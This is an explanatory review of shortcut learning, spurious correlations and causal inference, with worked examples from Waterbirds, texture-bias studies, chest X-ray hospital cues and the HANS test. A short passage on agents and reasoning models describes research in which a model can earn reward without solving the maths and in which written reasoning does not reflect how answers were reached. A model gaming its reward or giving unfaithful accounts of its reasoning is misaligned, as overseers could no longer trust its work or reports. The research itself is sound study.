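# Shortcut learning, adversarial fragility and what cause-effect benchmarks measure

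## Correlation, intervention and causal models

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model scores well on a test by relying on features that happen to accompany the right answer, and then makes mistakes when they don't. Neural networks, the models behind most current systems for recognising images and handling text, have a second weakness. Someone can change a network's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Both weaknesses are often cited as evidence that neural networks learn correlations rather than causes. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) discuss them together in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, and report the argument that a model can only cope with changed conditions if it has learned the causal mechanisms behind its data. Other researchers have built benchmarks, standard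 sets of test problems, intended to measure causal reasoning directly.

The argument and the benchmarks both depend on a distinction between predicting what one will observe and predicting what will happen if one acts.

### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "dog". Its developer starts with labelled examples and a function containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss on those examples, where the loss is a penalty for a wrong or underconfident answer. The output is usually a probability for each label, so the trained function approximates P(Y|X), the probability of label Y among inputs like X. Cho (2024) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that quite different processes in the world can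 produce the same P(Y|X), and that this training procedure cannot tell them apart.

The developer then tries the classifier on examples held back from training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out exactly what this measures. The score is the average loss ℓ over the n test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A test score estimates a model's expected error, which is its average error over all the examples that the same source could supply. The estimate is good if the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. Such a test is called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test. It can be very precise. With 10,000 test items and a true error rate of 5 per cent, chance typically moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points. On MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten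 digits, current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy, and there is little reason to doubt that they would do about as well on more digits from the same source.

An i.i.d. test cannot show which features a model used to get its score. If two rules give the same answers on everything the source produces, more items from that source cannot distinguish them. The score also measures performance only on that source. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that inferring an ability, such as image classification in general, from low error on one dataset always requires extra assumptions that must be defended separately.

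Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Cho imagines a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from coughs, temperature and other symptoms, trained in the winter of 2021 and still running in the winter of 2024. The disease produces the same symptoms, but far fewer people have it, so the model overestimates the chance of infection. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pattern of symptoms is ten times as common among infected people as among everyone else. If half of the people who come for a test are infected, someone with the pattern has a 10 in 11 chance of infection, or 91 per cent. If only one in a hundred is infected, the chance is 10 in 109, or 9 per cent, but a model that learned the old rate will still estimate it at 91 per cent.

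No training method can guard against every shift. Cho shows this with a two-label task in which a new environment swaps the probabilities of labels 0 and 1 for each input. Models that learned the old environment better do worse in the new one. Anyone who calls a model robust therefore has to say which shifts they mean.

The most important kind of shift here comes from what is usually called a "spurious correlation". According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), the phrase in statistics means a non-causal correlation, one that arises by chance or because a third variable drives the other two. This definition fits classifiers badly, because developers seldom know the causal structure behind their data and because it counts even a falling barometer's correlation with storms as spurious, although the barometer predicts them well. Cho describes an alternative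 based on stability, in which a correlation counts as causal if it holds both in training and in use, and as spurious if it changes. The first half of this seems too generous, since the barometer's correlation with storms can be stable without being causal. The second half is the useful one for classifiers: a spurious correlation is a statistical association between a feature and a label that does not hold when the circumstances producing it change.

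*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input x into two parts, x_c and x_s. Among examples with a given label, x_c has the same distribution in training and in use, while the distribution of x_s differs. A model that relies on x_s may do very well until that distribution changes.

### Confounders, causal graphs and do(x)

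Countries with more breeding storks have more human births. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, use this case to explain confounders, which are common causes that make two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Land area is the obvious candidate here, since a large country has room for more storks and more people. Correlations can also come from selection bias, which arises from how data are collected. A mechanic who examines only cars that will not start will find that a charged battery tends to go with a broken starter, because a car with neither fault would have started. This can happen even if the two faults are unrelated among cars in general.

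Separating causation from these cases requires asking what happens when somebody intervenes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X=x), or do(x) for short, for an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x from outside and leaves the rest of the system untouched. P(Y|X=x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y|do(X=x)) is the distribution Y would have if X were set to x in every case. Under the definition Mooij and colleagues use, X causes Y if P(Y|do(x)) differs from P(Y|do(x′)) for some pair of values x and x′. Doubling the number of storks would not change the birth rate, so storks do not cause births, however strong the correlation.

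A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ (short for "parents") are the direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ stands for everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks the direction of causation, from right to left. In Cho's illustration, the force of a push determines where a book ends up on a desk, but moving the book doesn't change the force. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and keeps all the other equations. On the graph, this removes every arrow that points into X.

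Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with two dice. X is their sum and Y is the first minus the second. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference must be 0, so P(Y=0|X=2) = 1. The intervention do(X=2) means reporting the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. This doesn't change the dice, so P(Y=0|do(X=2)) is 1/6, the same as without the intervention.

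### A drug that looks good and does harm

Seeing and setting can even point in opposite directions. Take an invented hospital. Z is 1 for patients with the mild form of an illness and 0 for those with the severe form, X is 1 for patients who take a certain drug, and Y is 1 for those who recover. Half of the patients have the mild form. Doctors give the drug to 80 per cent of mild cases and 20 per cent of severe ones. The graph has arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y, which makes Z a confounder. Among 1,000 patients the expected numbers are:

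| Form and treatment | Patients | Recoveries | P(Y=1 given X, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, drug (Z=1, X=1) | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Mild, no drug (Z=1, X=0) | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Severe, drug (Z=0, X=1) | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Severe, no drug (Z=0, X=0) | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |

An analyst who ignores Z finds 500 patients who took the drug, of whom 210 recovered, and 500 who did not, of whom 140 recovered. So P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.42 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.28, and the drug looks helpful. Yet it lowers the recovery rate by 0.1 in mild cases and by 0.1 in severe ones. Patients on the drug do better because four-fifths of them had the mild form to begin with:

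P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28

What would happen if everyone took the drug? Delete the equation by which doctors choose, and set X to 1. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, point to two quantities that survive this surgery. The share of mild cases remains 0.5, because handing out a drug does not change the illness that a patient arrived with. The recovery rate for a given form of the illness and a given treatment also stays put, because the way the body responds does not depend on why the patient took the drug. What does change is the make-up of the group on the drug. X no longer depends on Z, so mild cases are now half of that group, where they used to be four-fifths. Averaging the same recovery rates with the new weights gives:

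P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

Giving the drug to everyone, as against no one, lowers the recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.3. The general rule is the adjustment formula:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability P(y|x) is the same sum with P(z|x) in place of P(z). In a randomised trial, a coin decides who takes the drug, so P(z|x) equals P(z) and no adjustment is necessary.

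Adjusting for the wrong variable can bias the estimate of a treatment's effect. Pearl and colleagues describe a drug that affects blood pressure, which researchers measure at the end of the study. Adjusting for blood pressure gives the wrong answer because it is an effect of the treatment. Their backdoor criterion permits adjusting for a set of variables if none is a direct or indirect effect of the treatment X and together they block every path between X and the outcome Y that contains an arrow into X.

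That criterion assumes a known graph, which the data do not supply. Suppose the hospital never recorded Z. The data on X and Y would fit the explanation above, but they would fit equally well if doctors assigned the drug by coin toss and it actually raised the recovery rate from 0.28 to 0.42. More records would not distinguish between the two explanations. The effect of the drug is not identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions together do not determine it. Biologists can face the same problem. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the example of two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait reduces it, while knocking out the gene that only shares a common cause with the trait has no effect.

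Suppose a developer trains a model on the hospital's records to predict recovery from X alone. It learns recovery rates of 0.42 with the drug and 0.28 without it, and an i.i.d. test on further records from the hospital confirms both figures. When the hospital starts giving the drug to everyone, the model still predicts 0.42, but only 0.30 of the patients recover. A model that also takes Z as an input learns rates of 0.5 and 0.1 for patients on the drug, depending on Z. It stays accurate under the new policy because its inputs include Z, although its training was no more causal than the first model's.

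### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, the "ladder of causation". Schölkopf and colleagues have a medical question for each:

| Level | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is heart failure in a patient with these measurements? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | How would that probability change if we persuaded the patient to exercise regularly? | P(y given do(x)) |
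| Counterfactual | Would this patient have had heart failure if they had taken up exercise a year earlier? | P(y under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact happened) |

The upper two levels are easy to confuse. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet to distinguish them. A player who can win $10,000 by correctly calling a coin flip calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But on this flip, calling tails would have won the player $10,000.

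Even a perfect randomised trial may not settle a counterfactual. Of the mild cases above, 50 in 100 recover with the drug and 60 in 100 without it. The drug might help nobody and prevent 10 recoveries, in which case 10 of the 50 patients who stay ill on the drug would have recovered without it. Or it might rescue 40 patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm 50 who would otherwise have recovered, in which case all 50 who stay ill on the drug would have recovered without it. A trial would show the same recovery rates either way. So if a patient with the mild form took the drug and stayed ill, the chance that they would have recovered without it could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. A full structural causal model fixes this probability, because its equations determine what would have happened to the same patient, with the same noise terms, under either treatment.

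Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. For any structural causal model, there is another that matches it in every observational probability but differs in the effects of interventions. For almost every model, there is also another that matches it in every experiment but differs on some counterfactual. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Inferring the effects of interventions from observations, or counterfactuals from experiments, therefore requires assumptions, such as the graph assumed in the drug example.

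The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the upper two levels are not really distinct, since the idea of an intervention already involves thinking about what would happen if things were otherwise. Pearl answered that the levels differ in a technical sense. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts the dispute and partly sides with the critics about where the boundary lies. Maudlin has a point about the concept of intervention, but the drug example still shows a difference between the levels, because two models can predict the same results for every trial yet give different counterfactual answers about the patient.

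An ordinary image classifier trains only on observations, at the level of association. The theorem limits what can be inferred from such data without further assumptions, but it does not establish what any particular network has learned. That leaves three questions. Do neural networks rely on shortcuts in practice, and how often? If a tiny change to an input changes a network's answer, does that show the network lacks a causal representation, an internal description in terms of variables and mechanisms that predicts the effects of interventions? And what do causal benchmarks measure, if a model might pass them by shortcuts too? These benchmarks range from the Tübingen pairs, a collection of two-variable datasets with known causal directions, to recent tests of language models.

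## What a shortcut is, and the evidence that networks use them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show how a network can pass an i.i.d. test with a rule that nobody intended. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. Shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position would each be enough to sort these pictures correctly. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and label, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned to classify by position.

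### Four nested sets of decision rules

A decision rule here is any way of assigning labels to inputs. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into four sets, each lying inside the one before:

| Set | What its rules get right | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | Possibly nothing | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Training solutions | The training examples | Memorise every training picture |
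| I.i.d. solutions | Also new examples from the same source | Check the position |
| Intended solution | Also examples from suitably changed sources | Look at the shape |

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work.

Overfitting is a different fault, and an i.i.d. test reveals it. A network that has memorised its training pictures gets new ones wrong even when the stars and moons are in their usual places. Label noise means that some labels are wrong. If one star in twenty is randomly labelled "moon", a network that identifies every shape correctly will be marked wrong on those stars, but these errors are not evidence of which feature it uses.

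A shortcut is a rule that a model follows, and a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model doesn't use. In the star pictures, position correlates with the label, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image. Showing that a model has learned a shortcut therefore requires evidence that the model relies on the correlation, as well as evidence that the correlation exists.

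### Shape and background: a worked example

In a hypothetical task, photographs show two equally common kinds of animal. The animal's shape indicates the right label 90 per cent of the time, and the background does so 95 per cent of the time. The two cues are independent given the label, so the shape is no more likely to mislead when the background does. Later the background's association with the label reverses, so it indicates the right label only 5 per cent of the time.

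| Cues that point to the right label | Training and i.i.d. test | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Background only | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Shape only | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The choice between cues matters only when they conflict. In those conflicts, the background is right in 9.5 per cent of all cases and the shape in 4.5 per cent. The best classifier with access to both cues therefore always follows the background when they conflict, and the shape can change its confidence but not its answer. This classifier scores 85.5 + 9.5 = 95 per cent on the i.i.d. test and 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 per cent after the reversal. A classifier that uses shape alone scores 90 per cent on both tests.

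A developer who chose between these two classifiers by i.i.d. score would reject the intended one, gaining 5 points on the test but losing 85 after the reversal. This can happen even when training works correctly, because the background predicts the labels better than the intended rule does on data from the training distribution.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a dataset much like this example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95 per cent of waterbirds over water and 95 per cent of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so the researchers could score the four combinations of bird and background separately.

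ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, was first trained on ordinary photographs and then on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy, weighted to match the mix in the training data, was 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 60.0 per cent.

After a single pass through the training images, the same network behaved much more like the invented classifier above. Its average accuracy was 93.8 per cent and its worst-group accuracy 6.7 per cent, while a rule that used only the background would score 95 and 0. By the end of full training, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but it had not learned a rule that worked reliably on new exceptions and still made many errors on them.

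Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation in Waterbirds, but they found a similar gap in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where a correlation already existed, since few of the blond people are men. A network they trained to tell blond hair from dark was 94.8 per cent accurate on average and 41.1 per cent accurate in its worst group.

Waterbirds has since become a standard test for methods meant to prevent shortcuts, but success on it may not carry over to a modified version of the same task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed only the mix of species within the rare group, and most existing methods lost a notable part of their worst-group accuracy.

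### Shape against texture

A photograph of a real cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two by making 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these images to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score, usually called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

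shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for the other three networks. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. This network's shape bias was 81 per cent, so the architecture does not make a preference for texture inevitable.

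They also showed how little of an image the original task requires. A network that could analyse only patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet test images. A network of the same design, trained on the repainted images, did so for 10.0 per cent of the repainted test images.

Later work has weakened the claim about texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same shape bias as one which recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape in 4 per cent of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21 per cent, and neither in about three-quarters. People also did not agree well about the textures.

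Another problem is that the conflicting texture in the 2018 images covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the background texture raised the scores of standard networks about as much as training on stylised images did. Part of the gap between people and networks therefore came from how the test images were made.

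Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62 per cent on the finer grid.

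The 2018 and 2025 experiments differ on which cue matters most, but in both, the older networks relied on small-scale features and made little use of an object's overall outline. That finding looks better supported than the claim about texture.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, lean towards shape by default. The wording of the prompt can push them towards texture with little effect on accuracy. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared image networks trained with and without guidance from language. The standard networks still favoured texture, and language guidance moved them markedly towards shape.

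Vision-language models also have a shortcut that a pure image classifier lacks. They can answer from what is usually true without using the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested this with objects in unexpected colours, and the models reported the colour in the picture for 64 to 79 per cent of clean images.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Researchers built the tests above to expose shortcuts, but shortcuts have also turned up in medical imaging systems meant for diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of those from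 Indiana.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the joint score came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. On the Indiana images, which were not used in training, the network scored 0.815.

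Another network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image without the token.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was really responsible, Zech and colleagues varied it. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5 per cent, and only its split between the hospitals changed:

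| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on the internal test, but they did worse than the balanced network on the Indiana data. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its individual figures are uncertain. The pattern is still strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed the correlation themselves and the internal score changed with it.

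During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams made this problem nearly as bad as possible by taking all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Its networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. The drop was the same for simpler networks, and when the test counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

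DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose by 13.85, which multiplied the odds by about a million. For the positive patient, the odds fell by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Swapping the markers did not change the lungs in either image, so a network that based its answer on the lungs would have given about the same answer as before.

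Whether a dataset offers shortcuts depends heavily on how its images were collected. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used detectors that each look for one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. These could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result shows whether a shortcut was available, not whether a network used it, and other properties could still reveal the label in the curated collections. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a major reason why so few of the pandemic's X-ray models were fit for clinical use.

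### Word overlap in language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were doing this by checking whether the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This rule often works. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they found 2,158 examples that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it. But the rule fails when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors", because the words are the same but the meaning is different.

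The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs and covers three versions of the rule. The first requires only that the words overlap. The second requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the third, which is the strictest, requires it to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84 per cent on the MNLI test. On HANS it scored 95 to 99 per cent where the rule was right, but only 16, 4 and 16 per cent on the three versions, respectively, where the rule was wrong. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

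The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this. Online workers averaged 76 per cent on a sample of HANS, and they did about equally well whether the rule gave the right answer (75 per cent) or the wrong one (77 per cent). BERT's errors were also not simply due to missing information. It got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong, although earlier work had found that it handles grammatical tasks that depend on telling subjects from objects.

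BERT scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training data. The results were mixed when they left some sentence types out of that training. After training on passive sentences that do not imply the hypothesis, BERT misclassified every passive sentence that does, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

BERT is now several generations old, and its HANS scores don't show how current models would perform, but word overlap still matters in newer work. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is far larger than BERT, on inferences that involve metaphors. Scores tended to fall as the sentences shared fewer words, and the paper suggests that overlap may explain much of the models' success. However, sentence length changed along with overlap, so the comparison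 cannot separate their effects.

New test sets can also allow shortcuts. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a collection of inferences about Southeast Asian culture, a rule that looked only at word overlap got 56.95 per cent of the unfiltered items right, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing among the three labels. On the hard set left after filtering, the rule got 39.66 per cent right.

### Agents and reasoning models

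Language models that use tools can also learn a shortcut for deciding when to use them. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on factual questions and maths problems, adding a tag that resembled a web-index code to factual questions, for which searching is useful. The agent made many more needless searches when the tag appeared on a maths problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the paper's measure of search use rose by 39.2.

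The reverse experiment added programming-related tags to the maths problems in training. These tags caused almost no needless use of code on factual questions, although the data was just as imbalanced. During training, the agent had improved steadily at the factual questions but hardly at all at the maths. A spurious correlation in the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn a shortcut, even if it readily learns another shortcut of the same kind.

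When a model writes out its reasoning, the final answer may not show how the model reached it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) sets up such a case by making the correct answer to each maths problem equal to the problem's index number, so a model can earn its reward without doing any mathematics.

### Which rule is intended?

In each of these experiments, the experimenters had already decided what the model should use. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nobody is likely to dispute the intended solution for stars and moons, but other cases are harder.

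A cue that is relevant to the label can still be a shortcut, depending on how the model is used. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can infer a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at new hospitals. Suppose that men in some population are more likely to have COVID-19. A clinic that wants one overall estimate of risk would benefit from a model that takes sex into account. But if a doctor already knows the patient's sex and wants only the additional evidence from the lungs, the model's use of sex is a shortcut, because the doctor would count the same evidence twice.

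Texture is similar. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and a rule based on its texture fails on cartoons, silhouettes and laboratory composites but may never fail on images from a wildlife camera. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour. In those fields, perhaps nobody intends a network to use an object's outline.

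A correlation may also hold in every dataset and break only in use. Zech and colleagues describe the case of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of patients with the condition often show the tube. A network that looks for tubes could pass the usual safeguard, testing at other hospitals, because doctors there use tubes too. It would then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

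The definition does not cover correlations that can never break. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, with intermediate steps written out. The models skipped the intermediate step more often when c had certain values, including 0, that made the answer easier to guess. The paper calls these values shortcut features. But when c is 0 the product is always 0, so answering "0" without working out a − b is right on every possible test. Skipping the step is then a good way to get correct answers, and it is a fault only for someone who wants the written steps to show how the model reached its answer.

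People and animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. The rats passed the test without the ability it was meant to measure. The same paper compares shortcut learning to a student memorising a history chapter and doing well in a multiple-choice exam, which doesn't show whether the student understands history. BERT's failure on HANS is closer to the student's case, because the model probably had the grammatical information but had not learned to apply it to inference. A network's reliance on a shortcut in one task is therefore weak evidence about what else it represents.

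In practice, whoever builds the test decides which rule is intended, and the people who use the model may want a different one. McCoy and colleagues judged BERT by a strict standard of inference that three linguistically trained annotators met 97 per cent of the time and online workers 76 per cent. A company that wanted to predict how ordinary readers interpret a sentence could reasonably choose the workers' answers as its target. Once someone has chosen the rule and listed the circumstances in which it must keep working, experiments like these can determine whether a given model uses a shortcut.

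## Why training finds shortcuts, and what removes them

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The formula contains inputs, labels and a loss, but no term for the intended rule. If a shortcut and the intended rule give the same probabilities on every training example, they have the same average loss, so minimising it favours neither. If the shortcut predicts the labels better, as the background did for the invented animal photographs, minimising the loss favours the shortcut. When the losses are equal, which rule the network learns depends on its architecture and on gradient descent. Gradient descent is the algorithm that trains the network by repeatedly adjusting every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

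### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. If a feature is a single number, positive for one label and negative for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the two labels alternate across five bands of values, it needs four.

They generated data with 50 features, one simple and 49 five-band, each sufficient for perfect classification. After training, they shuffled features between examples to see which ones the networks used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference. The networks could still learn the complex features, reaching 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

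The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on an i.i.d. test set. Their training accuracy was at least 98 per cent, presumably because they memorised many of the examples that the simple feature misclassified, so it gave little sign of the problem.

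Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. But real photographs don't come with a count of straight pieces. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier experiments used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and a proof, again for networks with one hidden layer.

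### Gradient starvation

A second mechanism comes from the loss function. Write the label y as +1 or −1, and let the network's output f(x) be positive when it favours +1. The margin m = y·f(x) is then positive when the answer is right, and the logistic loss is:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m))

Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of this loss. At margin m, the slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.12 when m is 2 and 0.007 when m is 5. So once one feature has given an example a large margin, the example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

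A linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts training with both weights at zero. On every training example, the shortcut x₁ equals 3y and the intended feature x₂ equals y, so either one predicts y perfectly. Each step changes w₁ three times as much as w₂ because x₁ is three times as large. When the margin yf reaches 5, w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 0.5, so 4.5 of the margin comes from the shortcut and 0.5 from the intended feature. Without the shortcut, w₂ would have grown to 5 by the time the margin reached 5. On a new example where the shortcut has the wrong sign, the margin is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the model misclassifies the example with high confidence.

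If the training data included such an example, the slope of its loss would be 0.98, nearly 150 times that of an ordinary example. A few exceptions can therefore strongly influence training. A large network may still fit them by memorising them, as the Waterbirds network seems to have done with its 56 waterbirds on land.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more precise definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their parameters. In its example with points in a plane, a small network learned a curved boundary when only a curve could separate the two classes. When the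 points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, the network learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the data. Longer training and standard regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions, did not restore the curved boundary.

The proposed remedy, called spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large outputs:

minimise: Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + (λ/2) Σ f(xᵢ)²

The penalty, with strength λ, stops the first feature from producing very large margins, so the slope stays large enough for the network to learn others. This doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but it only encourages the network to use more features, which may include further shortcuts. The paper notes that starvation can also be useful when the neglected features would only have led to overfitting.

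### Predictive features and available features

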